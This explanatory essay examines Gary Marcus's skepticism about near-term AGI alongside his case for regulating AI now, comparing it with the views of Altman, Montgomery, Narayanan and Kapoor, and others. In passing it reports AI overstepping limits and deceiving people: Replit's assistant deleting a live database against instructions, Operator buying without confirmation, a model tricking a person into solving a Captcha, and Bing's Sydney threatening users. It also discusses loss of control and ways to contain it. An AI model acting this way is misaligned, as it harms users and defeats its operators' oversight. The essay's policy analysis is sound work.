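# Skepticism about near-term AGI and the case for regulating AI now

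## The question and the terms it uses

Skepticism about near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the view that human-level AI is not close. Some skeptics conclude that AI needs no special laws yet, while others want governments to regulate it now because of what existing systems do or could do. The best known of the second group is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who presented both his skepticism and his case for regulation to the US Senate in May 2023.

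Marcus has consistently held both views. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a New York Times essay of September 2025, he called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote and demanded legislation on harms ranging from deepfakes to cybercrime. In October 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his argument that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough. The next month, after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that the result did not mean AGI had arrived. The two views seem to conflict, because if the machines are as limited as he thinks, it is unclear why regulation is urgent.

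### Language models, agents and unreliability

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they reward the model for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check. ChatGPT, the familiar example of the finished product, combines several models behind a chat window and adds web access and content filters.

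An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an early agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The same fault in a chatbot would have produced bad text but spent no money.

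A system is unreliable when it is often right but sometimes badly wrong, and users can neither predict when it will fail nor easily tell when it has. For example, New York City's official chatbot gave business owners advice that was illegal to follow, and an owner who did not already know the law had little way to spot the error.

This differs from a high error rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and only on those, while agent B fails at random one time in ten on every task. A tester measures what Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency by running each task many times, finding its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A scores 1 because *p* is either 1 or 0 on every task, and agent B scores 0.64 because *p* is always 0.9. People who use agent A can learn which tasks to keep it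 away from, whereas people who use agent B have to check everything it does.

Reliability in this scheme has three parts besides consistency. Robustness is whether the system still performs well when a tool fails or someone rephrases an instruction. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its record. Safety is deliberately defined narrowly, as how bad the system's failures are. All four parts are separate from capability, so a modest system can be dependable within its range even when a very capable one is unreliable.

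### AGI and timelines

AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions vary, and some disputes about whether AGI is near are partly about what the word means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurable definition, under which an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. An AGI in this sense would, for example, remember a correction its user made on Monday and apply it on Friday without a reminder.

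The paper's co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is among the most prominent people warning that AI may escape human control. Their collaboration suggests that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can agree on a written definition of it. But the definition covers human-level thinking in an individual and leaves out economic value, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another gap: the psychological definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. These differences matter when a company claims to have achieved AGI. In September 2026, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus challenged the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the new model was AGI. Marcus found it impressive but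 expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Superintelligence goes further: AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. "Short" means within about a decade, and "long" means several decades or more. At the very short end, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. Marcus, in *the last few months have been devastating*, counted that estimate as support for his side, although a decade is at the outer edge of short. "Skeptic" is therefore a partly relative term. It means someone who doubts that AGI is near, whatever that person thinks about regulation.

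In 2023 GPT-4 earned less than half the available marks for mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests only what a well-educated adult might know. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community maintaining the checking software has verified it.

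### Why some critics think LLMs alone will fall short

Marcus and like-minded critics think that LLMs will not reach AGI by themselves, however large they grow. On their account, an LLM does much worse on cases that do not resemble its training data because it has learned statistical regularities without the underlying rules. In slides from May 2023, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, Marcus listed abstraction, reasoning, compositionality (working out the meaning of a whole from its parts) and factuality as weaknesses. He attributed the problem with factuality to the lack of a world model, meaning an internal record of what exists and how it behaves that the system can consult and update. He gives the same explanation for why LLMs hallucinate, or make things up, even when users tell them not to, a complaint he made in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for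 AGI* (2025). He would add symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, variables and stored facts, as a route planner or a database does. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 interview, calls the combination by its usual name, neurosymbolic AI. The neural network recognizes patterns and the symbolic part carries out exact steps. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, offer a small demonstration on a set of abstract puzzles, where a purely symbolic program combined with a leading neural one solved 31.53 percent, more than either solved alone.

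This thesis is about method and bears on dates only indirectly. According to Antithesis, Marcus also holds that the big AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic techniques. He welcomed GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models of unfamiliar game environments as a vindication, and called their robustness the key open question. But if the companies are already building hybrids, "LLMs alone will not get there" could be true and AGI could still be close. A skeptic about dates must also claim that the hybrids are far from general competence. Marcus has been less sure of that than his reputation suggests. After OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results in October 2026, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system behind them might be a real step toward AGI or might have no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

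### Four kinds of danger

"Dangerous" covers several things in this debate, and people often argue past one another by switching between them.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails at an ordinary task. In another case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. As early as March 2023, Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* quoted a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that LLMs let criminals write more convincing phishing messages, faster and in far greater numbers.

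Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot promptly stop. An agent that broke out of its test environment, hacked an outside website and kept going would be an example. The line between loss of control and an accident is blurry. Replit's assistant also disobeyed its instructions, but the harm came from a single act, not from a system its operators could not stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups loss of control with everyday reliability problems as malfunctions and treats malicious use separately.

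Accident, misuse and loss of control are ways harm can happen, while extinction is a level of harm that more than one of them might lead to. Existential risk is slightly broader than extinction risk because it also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive.

Marcus's position depends on the distinction between extinction and catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) quoted Hubinger's statement as a reason to act but did not share the fear, because he thinks humans are too widely spread, too diverse and too resilient for machines to wipe them out. He does take catastrophe seriously, and his examples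 are AI-generated pathogens, wars that start from AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Marcus calls his own p(doom) low and his "p(dystopia)" high.

### The apparent contradiction

The suspicion that skepticism and urgency do not fit together comes down to a short argument:

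1. Only highly capable AI is dangerous enough to need urgent new law.
2. Today's AI is not highly capable.
3. So today's AI is not dangerous enough to need urgent new law.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants urgent law for today's AI has to reject one of them. Marcus rejects the claim that only capable systems are dangerous. He argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. For example, one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. In 2023 he was worried about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but used everywhere and connected to everything. Present-harm critics reject the same premise. They want strong rules for the harms AI already causes, and they reject extinction as the frame for policy.

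Safety advocates want strong rules mainly because AGI or superintelligence may come soon and escape human control. They can accept the link between capability and danger but deny that today's AI is weak, or that it will stay weak long enough for lawmakers to wait. Skeptics who oppose new rules can accept the whole argument. Some people expect AGI soon and still oppose strong rules, which is also consistent. Under the argument, high capability is necessary for danger but may not be sufficient, and even if it is, they may think regulation would do more harm than it prevents.

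But "highly capable" can mean either "close to AGI" or "extremely good at some hard things", and by late 2026 no careful skeptic denies that AI is the latter. Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in the same post in which he denied that it showed AGI. A skeptic can therefore defend only the premise that today's AI is not close to AGI. The argument is then valid only if its opening premise becomes the much stronger claim that only systems close to AGI are dangerous enough to need urgent law.

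Views on timing and views on law therefore vary separately, and all four combinations have had prominent holders.

| | Strong new rules now | No strong new rules now |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Sam Altman (as of 2025) |
| **AGI not soon** | Gary Marcus | Andrew Ng |

"Strong new rules" means binding law written for AI. One example is a requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a system. Approval might depend on a safety case, which is a developer's documented argument, open to outside review, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The term does not cover lawsuits filed after harm has occurred. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticized the investor Joe Lonsdale for treating companies' liability for damage as an argument against regulation.

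Yudkowsky, a longtime theorist of AI risk, has called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Mowshowitz quotes his warning, made after the Riemann proof, of an extinction-level threat in the "unpredictably immediate future". Altman, the head of OpenAI, has changed his position, so it needs a date. In 2023 he sat beside Marcus at a Senate hearing and urged senators to consider regulation. By May 2025, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he had abandoned his calls for caution. He wrote in January of that year that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in May he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Ng is a machine-learning researcher. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites him for the view that the future is too uncertain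 for concerns about advanced AI to be worth much attention now. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.

The cells are broad enough that people in the same one can want quite different laws. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing US AI development and banning systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill. He wanted an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thought a permanent ban went too far and focused too little on the risks of existing AI.

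## Marcus's 2023 case for regulating unreliable AI

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee questioned Marcus, Sam Altman, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, about how Congress should regulate AI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, shows what Marcus claimed when senators pressed him about AGI and the dangers of AI.

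### How far away he thought AGI was

Marcus discussed AGI mainly in an answer about jobs. He said that, despite the hype, "we're not that close" to it, and predicted that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it was so unreliable, reasoned poorly and could not really plan. He said AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs when it arrived, which he guessed might take 50 years.

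The 50 years was a placeholder, because moments earlier Marcus had said that nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take 10 years or 100. When Blumenthal later asked about machines that improve themselves, Marcus answered that much more self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20, because researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods. He was firm that the systems of 2023 were not close to AGI, but very unsure how long it would take to get there. A range that starts at two years allows for an unwelcome surprise, so his case for regulation would have been weak if it had depended on AGI being far away.

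### The harms he described

Most of Marcus's examples had already happened. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. An open-source language model seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. It had asked why the person hadn't done it earlier and never suggested seeking human help. Another system, which its maker had offered to millions of children, coached a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

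Fabricated news was a different problem because it is usually deliberate. Marcus cited a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that found about 50 websites written by bots. He expected outsiders to use AI systems to sway elections and insiders to use them to manipulate markets. A lawyer had also told him that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a defense that becomes more plausible as fakes multiply.

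Marcus also worried that chatbots would shift people's opinions without anyone noticing, and perhaps without anyone intending it. He cited a Wall Street Journal article and a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views changed after they used a language model that generated opinionated text. Outsiders did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on, so they could not tell which way it might shift users' opinions.

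The last danger came from giving models access to the internet. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT, an outside developer had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model go online and work with source code. Marcus said it frightened him. He thought web search was probably fine and worried more about models that could order equipment or chemicals.

These cases show that such failures happen and that the companies' safeguards did not stop them, but they don't show how common the failures are, which limits them as evidence. A skeptical senator could have replied that any product with millions of users will produce some horror stories. Marcus's argument includes an answer to this objection, although he never set it out in one place.

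### From unreliability to danger

In his opening statement Marcus warned of a "perfect storm" of "corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, lack of adequate regulation, and inherent unreliability". Two months earlier, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus had added access to the world, which he thought mattered more than intelligence. The pieces fit together as a product:

expected harm ≈ failures per use × number of uses × harm per failure × share of failures that nobody catches in time

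Unreliability raises the first term, wide deployment raises the second, access raises the third, and weak oversight raises the fourth. Marcus did not write this formula, but it explains why he repeatedly named these conditions together.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. If a thousand testers hold ten conversations each, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of them will see the fault. If the company then releases the chatbot to 100 million people who each use it once a day, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day, even though the model is no smarter than it was in the laboratory. If the chatbot can also order the drugs it recommends, each failure does more damage. If no outsider can inspect it or take it off the market, the failures continue until the company chooses to act.

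Marcus could doubt that AGI was near and still want AI regulated immediately because this calculation doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. It does depend indirectly on capability, because millions of people have to find a system good enough to use, and businesses have to trust it enough to connect it to their accounts and software. Marcus aptly called the AI he feared "mediocre", since a really bad system would never get the users or the access.

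Marcus had some evidence for each term in early 2023. On reliability, Marcus (2024) later observed in *Taming Silicon Valley* that companies often fix the errors critics publish, only for similar ones to turn up. On scale, *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, a February 2023 essay by Marcus and the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner, mentioned a science fiction publisher that had stopped taking submissions because machine-written stories were swamping it. AI did not need to be intelligent to cause that harm. On access, Marcus pointed to Adept.AI, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software, and to OpenAI's own finding that a model could trick a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out.

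By mid-February 2023, weak oversight had led Marcus to largely stop writing about technical questions and turn to policy. That month Microsoft released a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, as part of its Bing search engine. It threatened users, declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had expected systems like this to make things up. He had not expected Microsoft to keep Sydney on the market, because in 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, when Tay began producing racist abuse. According to Marcus and Rempel Garner, disturbing incidents with Sydney had also occurred months before the public launch. Marcus now thought a good deal less of the companies, though his opinion of the technology had barely changed.

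The product describes accidents better than misuse. A propagandist wants a tool that dependably follows instructions, so a more reliable model could make misuse worse. Marcus replied, in a 2024 interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, that today's AI lends itself to misinformation and phishing because it is so bad at facts. This has some merit, since a system that checked its own claims might refuse to write false ones. But a system could also get facts right and still lie for a user, because refusing to lie is a separate skill. For elections and fraud, Marcus's case rests mainly on scale, low cost and weak oversight.

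### Current AI as a rehearsal

*AI risk ≠ AGI risk* makes a second argument for acting early. Marcus called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for future machines that might be even harder to control. If companies and governments cannot manage chatbots, he saw little reason to expect them to manage something stronger. He was responding partly to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Marcus thought that wording was exactly right. In a tweet, he had suggested a 1 percent chance of disaster as what he called a thought experiment, adding that the true figure was unknown but "not 0%".

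The rehearsal argument assumes that more capable AI will arrive eventually, though not by any particular date, and that what people learn from regulating today's systems will carry over to later ones. Marcus's own view of LLMs casts some doubt on the second assumption. In the same essay he agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. If AGI will come from a different technology, methods for testing or restraining LLMs may be of little use when it arrives. Institutions would carry over better. An agency with experienced inspectors and a legal right to see companies' data would be worth having whatever technology AI used. The rehearsal argument is therefore a good argument for creating an agency, but a weaker one for rules tailored to chatbots.

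### What he proposed

Marcus modeled his main proposal, made with Rempel Garner, on drug regulation. They wanted governments to pause the release of new AI to hundreds of millions of people while research continued under ethical rules. They compared this to testing a new drug in small trials and then larger ones before it reaches pharmacies. They opposed both an outright ban and leaving companies alone, and cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the harm loose oversight can allow.

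At the hearing Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus named a safety review before widespread release, a nimble agency that could monitor products and recall them, and money for research on safer AI. Four weeks later Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, gave the senators a longer list. With the details he added aloud at the hearing, it comes to this:

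| Proposal | What Marcus asked for |
|---|---|
| Review before release | A process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), modeled on clinical trials, that balances the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments. Small research releases would need little more than registration. |
| Safety case | The company argues that its system is safe and that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside experts evaluate the argument and can demand more data. |
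| National agency | A body, probably at cabinet level, that watches for new risks and opportunities, coordinates existing agencies and finds gaps in the law. |
| Global agency | A body that coordinates policy between countries. |
| Licensing and watermarking | Both compulsory for all deployed generative AI, so that investigators can trace harms and liability. |
| Audits after release | Government-backed checks for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, with the power to recall a product. |
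| Liability | Companies answer for harms they cause indirectly, for example when people use their tools to mass-produce misinformation or run armies of criminal bots. |
| Research on values | Public money for AI that can reason about human values. |

He also wanted companies to disclose their training data and independent scientists to have the power to evaluate the systems. His copyright demands, such as requiring the owner's consent to use protected work, concern fairness to artists and do not depend on whether AI is safe.

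### Which proposals follow from unreliability

The reviews and audits follow most directly from the premise that AI is unreliable. If neither users nor makers can predict how a system will fail, someone independent should examine it before 100 million people depend on it, and keep examining it afterwards. But the same premise weakens the case for review before release, because a reviewer may also miss a failure that nobody can predict. Unlike a pill, which is chemically the same in a clinical trial and in the pharmacy, a chatbot on general release gets questions that no tester thought of.

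Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the biggest scientific difficulty was working out how models generalize, meaning what they have memorized and what they can do with something new. If the test questions were already in the training data, a good score is weak evidence that the model can handle new cases. Reviewers therefore need developers to disclose what the model was trained on.

He also suggested that a company might release a system to a million or ten million people, but not to 100 million or a billion, so that any trouble would show up sooner. The imaginary medical chatbot above would give about one dangerous answer a day if released to one million daily users, and the company could catch the fault before expanding to 100 million. This works only if someone records failures and has the authority to stop the expansion. The audits and the recall power are probably the strongest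 items on the list, and the review before release depends on them.

The case for a national agency also depends on the premise that existing agencies and courts cannot do the job. Marcus argued that the risks were too many and the technology too fast-moving for bodies that attend to AI part-time. Senator Josh Hawley, who expected the industry to gain control of any agency, suggested letting injured people sue. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he pointed out that litigation can take a decade or more and that the law had no settled way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation at once. He also acknowledged the danger of industry capture, warning that rules might keep small companies out while achieving nothing. Blumenthal raised a more practical objection, warning from long experience in law enforcement that companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without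 money and expertise. He said he could think of five regulatory failures for every success, and the agencies he listed as having that record included the FDA, which was Marcus's model. These objections do not refute the case for an agency, but they do mean that making one work would be harder than passing a law to create it.

The case for a global agency assumes that national rules would be evaded across borders or conflict with each other. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus repeated a call he had made with a co-author in The Economist for a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. He argued to the senators, largely on grounds of cost, that companies would not want to train a separate expensive model for each of some 190 countries, so they might welcome common rules. That explains why companies might cooperate, but it has little to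 do with unreliable chatbots. When Chair Richard Durbin asked how such a body would get its authority, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade.

Licensing and watermarking mostly address misuse, since a company whose chatbot defames somebody is already easy to identify. They also depend on the people who cause harm using systems that carry the mark. Two of Marcus's most alarming examples, the model in the suicide case and Auto-GPT, were open source, and anyone who runs such software on a private machine can remove a watermark or never add one. Holding a company liable when its own product gives lethal advice is an ordinary extension of product law, but holding it liable when criminals deliberately use the product to cause harm requires the moral premise that toolmakers share responsibility for what their customers do, which people reject for many other tools.

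Of the items on Marcus's list, research on values depends most on his scientific views. At the hearing he said that AI cannot yet understand harm in the full sense of the word, because developers can only label examples and have the system judge whether a new case resembles them. In his written replies, he called generative AI "not a good substrate" for reasoning about human values and said better technology was a long way off. Someone who expects further training to make LLMs dependable could drop this item and still accept the rest.

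### What Altman and Montgomery wanted

At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Altman agreed with Marcus about a good deal, including a new agency, licenses and independent audits, but their reasons were different. Altman wanted licenses for models above a threshold of capability. He said computing power would be the easiest way to set that threshold, but he preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He agreed with Senator Mazie Hirono that labeling AI-generated images hardly required a licensing scheme. Licensing, he said, was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and "not for what these models are capable of today."

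For current systems, Altman relied more on disclosure, companies' own policies and existing law. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) stressed that many laws already applied to OpenAI's products. He also disputed the first step of Marcus's argument, telling Blumenthal that users are "pretty sophisticated" and understand where the mistakes are likely to be. If that were generally true, AI's errors would be much less dangerous, because people would know when to check. Altman then added that users may think less critically about the answers as models improve. This worry supports Marcus's argument more than Altman's, because a more accurate system could do just as much harm if people checked it less carefully.

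In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) argued for regulating the uses of AI. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes differ because people use them differently, and hardly anyone regulates the wrench. She asked for stricter rules where the risks are greater, a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, and mandatory assessments of high-risk systems for bias and other harms. She said that regulating the technology apart from its uses would be "a serious error" and that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". Marcus, who gave his opening statement right after hers, told the senators that the systems were difficult to control.

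Montgomery's approach has the advantage of not requiring agreement on what counts as AGI. A bank that discriminates in lending is breaking the law whether it relied on software or a loan officer. The approach is less well suited to general-purpose chatbots. Her example of a low-risk use was a chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts an email, but the same program will also answer a suicidal person, even though nobody classified it as a medical product. Hirono raised a similar objection, that one tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded to Senator Lindsey Graham that some AI tools might need a license, and she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

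The three proposals would have treated the same systems differently. If a company gave a mediocre chatbot to 100 million people, Marcus would have required a safety case first. Altman's licensing would not have applied if the model fell below the threshold, and Montgomery's rules would have depended on how people used it. Montgomery's rules would have been the strictest for a program that helps a few hundred employers screen applicants, because the scale is too small for Marcus's heaviest scrutiny and the model too weak for Altman's. Altman's scheme could have covered a very powerful model that a company used only in its own laboratory, since he proposed licenses for development as well as release. Marcus's proposal would hardly have applied to that model. Although Marcus had signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, he told Hawley that the pause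 to focus on was in deployment, until companies had good safety cases.

The main gap in Marcus's 2023 proposals is that they use the number of users as the trigger for regulation. This makes sense if harm comes from mass exposure to an unreliable product, but it would miss a system that could do serious damage before it had any customers. Marcus did not think AI had reached that point. Near the end of the hearing, he said that the witnesses had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk" and that regulators would need to think about it as machines came to do more than converse.

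### What *Taming Silicon Valley* added

Marcus published a book-length version of the case in September 2024. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Hoffmann quotes its thesis that "we are not on the best path right now, either technically or morally". Much of the book covers the same harms, and its main addition is an account of why companies would not fix them on their own.

Marcus's account is economic. In his interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in a river and leave society to clean up. Economists call such harms externalities because they fall on people who neither make the product nor buy it. A teenager whose classmates use an AI tool to fake nude pictures of her suffers harm that the tool's maker does not bear. A company in that position will release too much too early even if its managers are decent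 people. This strengthens the 2023 argument, which had treated corporate irresponsibility as a fact about Microsoft and its rivals during one bad period. The economic account also covers misuse, not just accidents, so it repairs some of the weakness in the argument from unreliability.

Marcus had also become less willing to assume the managers were decent. In May 2023 he had told the senators that Altman's sincerity was more apparent to someone sitting beside him than it would be on television. The book has a chapter on the "moral descent" of Silicon Valley. Marcus told Hendrix that some executives talk about AI destroying the world to distract attention from present harms they do not know how to fix. He thought the worst culprit might be Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who, according to Marcus, had warned that AGI might kill everyone within three years and had done nothing to slow the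 race. Marcus admitted that he did not know what Amodei really believed. The charge is also in some tension with *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, where he had complained that criticizing people for worrying about the wrong risks helps nobody. He could reply that he was now criticizing companies, not researchers, and he did say that it was good for some people to study the doomsday scenarios.

The book also adds the idea that regulation could improve the science. Marcus wanted the government to fund alternatives to LLMs and offer tax incentives for AI that benefits society. He told Hendrix that investors had spent perhaps $50 billion in two years on making the same kind of neural network bigger, and he compared the result to the 1920s, when biologists were so sure that genes were made of protein that hardly anyone looked elsewhere. This part of the case is more vulnerable to later developments than the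 rest. If LLMs became dependable, or if companies developed hybrids of the kind Marcus favors without public help, there would be less reason to steer research, but the argument from externalities would not be affected.

Marcus called a strong, nimble agency the best thing Congress could create, but he did not expect Congress to act soon. So in the book he also appeals to the public, asking readers, among other things, to boycott generative AI companies that do not pay the artists and writers whose work they use. He thought people could easily wait for a better product, as they would if airlines kept crashing. But passengers avoid a dangerous airline to save their own lives, while much of the harm Marcus described falls on people other than the user, as he acknowledged to Hendrix. Customers have little selfish reason to give up a cheap product that harms strangers. Governments usually regulate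 pollution, instead of leaving it to shoppers, for the same reason, so the externality argument supports the agency better than the boycott.

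## Skeptics who want different rules or fewer

Marcus wants a federal agency to review AI systems before companies release them widely. Other skeptics of near-term AGI have reached different conclusions about the law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare society for AI's failures than limit who may build or hold powerful models. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, and the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas would regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics who focus on AI's present harms want strict rules, but ones that target companies' power and their treatment of data and workers.

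### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal," meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

They separate stages that people often treat as one. A laboratory invents a method, such as the LLM, and companies build products with it. Individuals and organizations then have to adopt the products and change how they work, which can take decades. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came only when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

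Danger slows adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours, and losing games harmed no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement but needed more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how far they could expand each round of testing on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent figure in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a barrier to adoption can fall quickly without any change in how workplaces are organized.

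Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, and they reject the label "AI skeptics". They are skeptics only in the sense that they don't expect AGI to arrive suddenly. They argue that as machines take over some tasks, people move to others, so the list of economically valuable work that an AGI would have to master keeps changing. Marcus, by contrast, expects LLMs to run into inherent limits. An impressive new model is therefore evidence against Marcus's view but, they say, not against theirs. A theory compatible with any breakthrough is hard to test, though they do say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improved itself.

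### Capability and power

Slow adoption matters mostly to their economic argument. Their safety argument depends on a distinction between capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it). A model may be able to write a flawless order for a bank transfer, but it can't move money until someone gives it access to an account.

People who fear losing control of AI usually reason that more capable systems will gain more power, which humans will then be unable to control. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from gaining that power, mostly with methods that engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it when it crosses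 a set threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible.

This is close to Marcus's claim that power matters more than intelligence and often depends on access. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Marcus about who will restrict access. They expect businesses to do much of it out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. If a company told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and the robot ignored traffic laws, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

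Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Regulators played a small but useful part by setting standards, gathering evidence and overseeing companies that knew they could lose their licenses. But this is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and market forces did not correct them. One reason is that researchers still argue about which social harms come from a feed, whereas people can usually trace a crash to a faulty car.

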